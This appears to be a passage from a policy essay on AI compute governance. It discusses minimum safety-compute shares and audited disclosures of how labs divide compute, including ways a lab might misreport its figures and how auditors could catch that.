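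The AI Futures Project would avoid most of these judgments by requiring labs to publish the results and code from their safety compute. A lab that used this compute for capability research would then be funding work its competitors could also use. Labs could withhold approved details, such as a model's architecture, and researchers could ask auditors for more exceptions. But labs may keep their best models and methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the results less informative about the systems that matter. Alternatively, auditors could check the work privately, estimate how much it helps the lab's capabilities, and adjust the minimum accordingly.

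Publication also wouldn't stop genuine safety research from advancing capabilities. In its modeling, the AI Futures Project assumes that the 25 percent for safety advances capabilities as much as another 5 percent of capability research would, which doubles the effective share of capability research from 5 to 10 percent.

The AI Futures Project also concedes that a constant share of compute adds most of the time while models are still relatively weak, not late in the period, when the project considers time most valuable. A share that rises with capability would partly fix this. Gan's model supports the opposite schedule, with the most safety research early on. A lab that isn't sure which is right could set a moderate minimum now and add a trigger for raising it later.

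Rivals are the hardest problem for a lab acting alone. If it keeps a demanding promise and they make none, it may lose its lead and much of its influence over how others behave. A legal minimum for all US companies would remove this disadvantage against US rivals. The AI Futures Project adds that a government could more easily misuse subjective risk assessments against a company it disliked than a percentage that applied to every company. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

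A US law would not apply to Chinese labs. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US progress stopped, because Chinese labs learn so much from American models and methods. That would allow time for a temporary minimum on safety compute. But Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would require an international agreement.

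A lab that can't wait for a law could include an exception in its promise. For example, the minimum might fall from 20 to 10 percent of R&D compute if an outside evaluator confirmed that a competitor without a similar commitment had a more capable model. The evaluator has to decide whether the exception applies, because a lab in a close race can nearly always convince itself that a rival is about to overtake it.

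## Checking that a lab divides its compute as it says

Outsiders can hold a lab to a promise about compute only if they trust its figures, and those figures come from the lab's own records. In a verified compute allocation disclosure, much as in financial reporting, the lab reports regularly on how it used its compute, and an outside auditor checks the report. In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed a procedure for this that starts with the logs of individual jobs and ends with a published table.

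### From job logs to a published table

The lab first builds a database of every job on its chips. Each entry lists who ran the job, when, on which chips and for how many chip-hours. Research entries also list the code and datasets, and inference entries also list the model and the amount of text it processed. One made-up entry in the proposal is for a training script that used 96,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips.

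Entries also link to each other. A research job points to the AI agent that started it and to any jobs or agents it started, and a monitoring job points to the work it checks. An auditor could follow these links from an AI worker to every experiment it launched. A lab with such a log could report the compute that runs its AI workers separately from the compute their experiments use. Anthropic's 12 percent figure leaves that split unclear.

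Next, the lab converts hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents. The conversion ratio can change the result. Suppose a lab uses 40,000 hours on new chips for capability research and 100,000 hours on H100s for customers. Capability research takes half the compute if a new chip counts as 2.5 H100s, but 44 percent if it counts as two. Both ratios could be defensible, because a chip may be 2.5 times as fast at arithmetic but only twice as fast at moving data. Dean and Larsen therefore want labs to publish their ratios.

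People and AI classifiers then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. Finally, the lab estimates its idle capacity, which includes spare chips on standby, downtime and new racks not yet in use. A stuck job still holds its chips, so its hours presumably count toward the job's category, not idle capacity.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with this example, which is not a measurement of any lab:

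| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer inference that feeds back into training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Capability R&D | 64% |
| Other R&D | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Capability work takes 66 percent, including the customer inference that feeds back into training. If all the other R&D were safety research, safety would take about 6 percent of R&D compute (4 out of 68), close to what Anthropic reported for one week in July.

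The lab could publish such a table every two weeks, along with its methods, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and an estimate of the error. It would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as something other than capability work.

### Deciding what counts as capability work

Sorting the jobs is the hardest step. Under Dean and Larsen's strict rule, a job is capability work if it improves capabilities at all. That includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running AI workers for any of these purposes. They concede that a crisp definition is hard to give, but they think the exact wording matters little as long as a lab can't use the exempt part of its internal compute to advance capabilities much.

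Westover and Sheffield begin with three requirements for a definition. Limiting the work it covers has to slow AI progress substantially. The limit must still work when companies reframe their projects to escape it. Experts should mostly agree on how to classify a job, even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

Counting everything would meet all three requirements, but Westover and Sheffield exempt narrow safety and product work. The exemption leaves room for safety research and lets outsiders keep their access to the models. That access spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do.

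An invented example shows why it can be safer to count harmless work toward a limit on capability work than to exempt work that speeds up AI progress. A lab may use 20 units of compute for capability work, and nobody is sure whether a project that needs 5 units should count. If the auditor wrongly counts it, the lab has to drop the project or give up 5 units of other research. If the auditor wrongly exempts it, the lab can do 25 units of capability work. A wrong exemption also tends to lead to more of them, because other teams will design projects that resemble the exempt one, whereas a lab whose project was wrongly counted can redesign it until it clearly qualifies for exemption.

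Four jobs would probably come out as follows under these principles and Dean and Larsen's definition:

| Job | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training run for a larger model | Capability | It produces a more capable model |
| Interpretability study | Exempt if it is narrowly about safety, otherwise capability | Some findings help only with detecting misbehavior, while others suggest better ways to train |
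| AI worker fixing shared code | Capability | Training runs and experiments use the code too |
| Customer conversations later used in training | Capability, for the part that feeds back | The lab learns from them, even if it paraphrases them first |

The interpretability study is the most likely to cause arguments. A test of whether a probe catches deception should qualify for the exemption, but a study of how a model stores facts might lead to a better design for the next model, and nobody may know that until the study is finished.

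Westover and Sheffield consider jobs that use little compute negligible, so how a lab classifies a single repair to shared code hardly matters. But if thousands of AI workers repair code all day, how the lab classifies their work can noticeably change its total.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) aims for accounting standards that are practical and hard to game but don't discourage responsible risk management. The strict rule of counting all mixed work as capability work makes gaming harder, but it can discourage useful safety research. Once a lab reaches its limit on capability work, each unit of mixed safety research displaces a unit of pure capability research, so the lab has a reason to drop the safety methods that customers would also like.

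### How a report could mislead

According to Lifland, the auditor has to confirm both that the lab uses the compute in the records as it reports and that it isn't using any other compute.

A lab could keep some of the compute it uses out of its own database by having a partner run experiments on the partner's chips, or by using another company's public models for its research. But large amounts of compute would still leave financial records. Renting 100,000 H100s at $2 an hour each costs about $1.75 billion a year. A financial auditor would be unlikely to miss a payment that large unless the partner had bundled the chips into a bigger deal.

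Outside estimates are less helpful for finding omissions of this size. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI ranges from about 1.25 to 2.2 million H100-equivalents, so the company could leave out 100,000 and still report a plausible total. Supply contracts would be a better check. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that, as of early November, Anthropic had not filed its contracts to buy computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft with its prospectus.

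A lab could hide capability work in customer traffic in two ways. It might train on conversations that it reports only as customer service, so each log entry for inference has to state whether the output is used for training. It might also run its own research through an account disguised as a customer's. The log normally includes transcripts of inference, but some customers' agreements forbid the lab to keep them. For those accounts, an auditor has only details such as the model, the time and the amount of text. It could help to compare usage with invoices and look more closely at any account that uses a lot of compute but is charged nothing.

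The 30 project descriptions are meant to catch relabeled research. The lab would pick projects with probability proportional to their compute, so a large mislabeled project is more likely to be picked than a small one. If a tenth of the exempt compute is really capability work, a sample of 30 has a 96 percent chance of including some of it. If only 2 percent is, the chance is 45 percent for one report but 97 percent over six reports, which span about three months. These figures assume that readers recognize capability work when they see it. The auditor should draw the sample and compare the descriptions with the code, because a lab could otherwise describe a project misleadingly.

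Dean and Larsen also propose that each report explicitly state that the lab isn't using outside compute for capability work or misclassifying such work. They expect chief executives and boards to check more carefully before making such statements. Executives could still lie, employees could conspire without the executives' knowledge, and teams could drift toward whatever makes the numbers look better without intending to deceive.

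### What a 6 percent error would mean

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a lab under a limit would have a strong incentive to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even with that incentive.

No audit has tested this figure. It comes from Dean and Larsen's analysis of how a lab might cheat and how well the countermeasures would work, so the error could be larger if they overlooked a method of cheating. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they write that they are not very confident in any given detail.

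How useful the figure is also depends on what it is a percentage of. If the error is 6 percent of the reported capability share, a lab that reports using 20 percent of its compute for capabilities uses at most 21.2 percent. If the error is 6 percent of all compute, the lab could be using 26 percent, which is 30 percent more capability compute than it reports. By Greenblatt's formula, that is enough to make its research between 13 and 30 percent faster.

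Even with the larger error, an auditor could be sure whether a lab had cut capability work from 66 to 20 percent of its compute. But that error would be far too large for checking a typical safety share. In the example disclosure, all R&D outside capability work takes only 4 percent of compute, so a lab could falsely claim to have doubled it without being caught. An auditor checking a safety minimum should therefore examine the safety projects directly, which is feasible because there are far fewer of them.

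### Why most plans for pacing need such checks

Lifland argues that nearly every plan for pacing AI development, short of switching the chips off altogether, requires verifying how labs allocate their compute. A lab can break almost any rule, even one that doesn't mention compute, by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody is watching. For instance, if a law required monitoring of all AI workers, a lab could run unmonitored workers on hidden chips.

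Under a six-month deployment lag, a lab may use only models at least six months old for AI research (elifland and romeo, 2026, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*). Evan Hubinger favors blocking internal use of new models over moving compute away from capability research. Elifland and romeo consider caps on research compute about as good as lags or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. To verify a lag, an auditor has to know which model every internal job is running and make sure that the lab isn't getting research help from its own newer models through customer accounts, or from another company's newer models.

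Lifland makes a stronger case for finding hidden compute than for classifying every job. Under an agreement to stop large training runs, auditors must confirm that no data center is running one, but they don't have to decide whether an interpretability study counts as capability work. They need to classify every job only if the rule caps capability compute or sets a minimum for safety compute. For a deployment lag, they only need to separate AI research from other internal work.

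Lifland also gives a reason to limit research compute, not just training runs. If a lab delays its next run but keeps looking for better methods, it builds up unused improvements that others could steal in the meantime and that could produce a sudden jump when the run goes ahead. Slowing the research avoids both problems, but auditors must then know how much compute the research uses.

### Objections about secrecy, cost and gaming

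Labs can object that the figures would help competitors, who could tell from a report every two weeks when a lab had started a big training run. Anthropic has already withheld evidence about its research speed from METR's published assessment for a similar reason. The auditor could see the detailed figures while the public sees only quarterly averages. Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but less necessary than verification. The project descriptions are also less revealing than they sound, since they cover only work that supposedly does little to improve capabilities.

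Labs might not trust the auditor with their secrets either. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that taps the data center's network and analyzes the data in a sealed environment. The system produces a report in a format both sides have agreed on, and is designed to reveal nothing else. Neither side has to trust the other's digital equipment, because the design relies on repeated computation, cross-checks and physical monitoring.

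The survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes that these technical tools aren't ready to deploy. Until they are, according to the survey, countries that agreed to pause training would probably have to switch off their data centers and check on each other with inspectors and satellites. Auditing a company that cooperates is easier than policing a hostile government, so domestic disclosures can start before these tools are ready. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that people could verify now or soon, partly because compute is measurable and few companies have much of it.

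The direct cost looks small. A hypothetical team of 50 auditors, at $500,000 a year each, would cost $25 million a year, less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's annualized compute spending in the third quarter of 2026. The time engineers spend building the log could be a bigger burden, although Anthropic must already keep fairly good records to have calculated its safety share.

Others object that slowing AI progress would delay its benefits. The think tank IFP stresses that these could include economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. It would shift resources only after specific kinds of automated AI research passed a danger threshold, and would move them to uses such as serving customers and developing new applications. But disclosure alone doesn't slow AI progress, and IFP's plan would need records too. An auditor would have to separate the dangerous kinds of automated research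 from all other research, which may be harder than separating capability work from the rest.

Gaming is the most serious objection, but the main alternatives have the same problem. One requires companies to convince auditors that each model is safe before deploying it. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) expects this to let companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval," because nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Counting chip-hours takes less judgment, though classifying the jobs still takes some.

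In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice and that many proposed mechanisms are flawed. He concludes that people should develop enforcement mechanisms now, before policymakers adopt a bad one. A voluntary trial of compute disclosures would fit that advice, but low error rates in the trial would be weak evidence of how well disclosures would work under a binding cap, since labs would have little reason to cheat in the trial. In a better test, a team inside the lab would hide a known amount of capability work to see how much of it the auditor finds.

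### Legal channels and adoption so far

Dean and Larsen want labs to publish the figures somewhere that false reporting has serious consequences. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish. The law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which would pay for about 13 minutes of Anthropic's compute at its third-quarter rate. They therefore want to move the disclosures into financial filings, or under a regulation with serious penalties, as soon as possible.

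In the United States, investors can sue over material misstatements in the documents for a share sale, and the executives who sign them can be personally liable. But a fact is material only if it would matter to a reasonable investor. The division of compute between customers and R&D probably would, but a shift of two percentage points from safety to capability research might not, so a regulator would have to specifically require labs to disclose the split between the two kinds of research.

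Securities filings already contain some of the information, such as the split between R&D and customers that Downing found in Anthropic's prospectus. Strauss and O'Reilly expect the filing to set a precedent for other labs that go public, and want the US Securities and Exchange Commission to use its power to request more information. They focus on financial risk, but the commission could use the same power to ask how a lab calculates its split.

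Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that complying with his proposed legislation should not shield a company from liability if it fails to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and adds that liability alone is not enough. Under Amodei's approach, a lab could pass an audit of its compute and still be liable for harm.

No company appears to have adopted the whole procedure. Anthropic has come closest with its one-week measurement and its plan for outside evaluators, who would also verify safety practices and report incidents. The plan doesn't commit Anthropic to regular reports in a fixed format, as the proposed disclosures would.

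The US government has so far concentrated on general audits. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the White House said on December 3, 2026, that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Those standards could require labs to log every large computing job. Requiring logs early matters because an auditor can't reconstruct records that a lab never kept.
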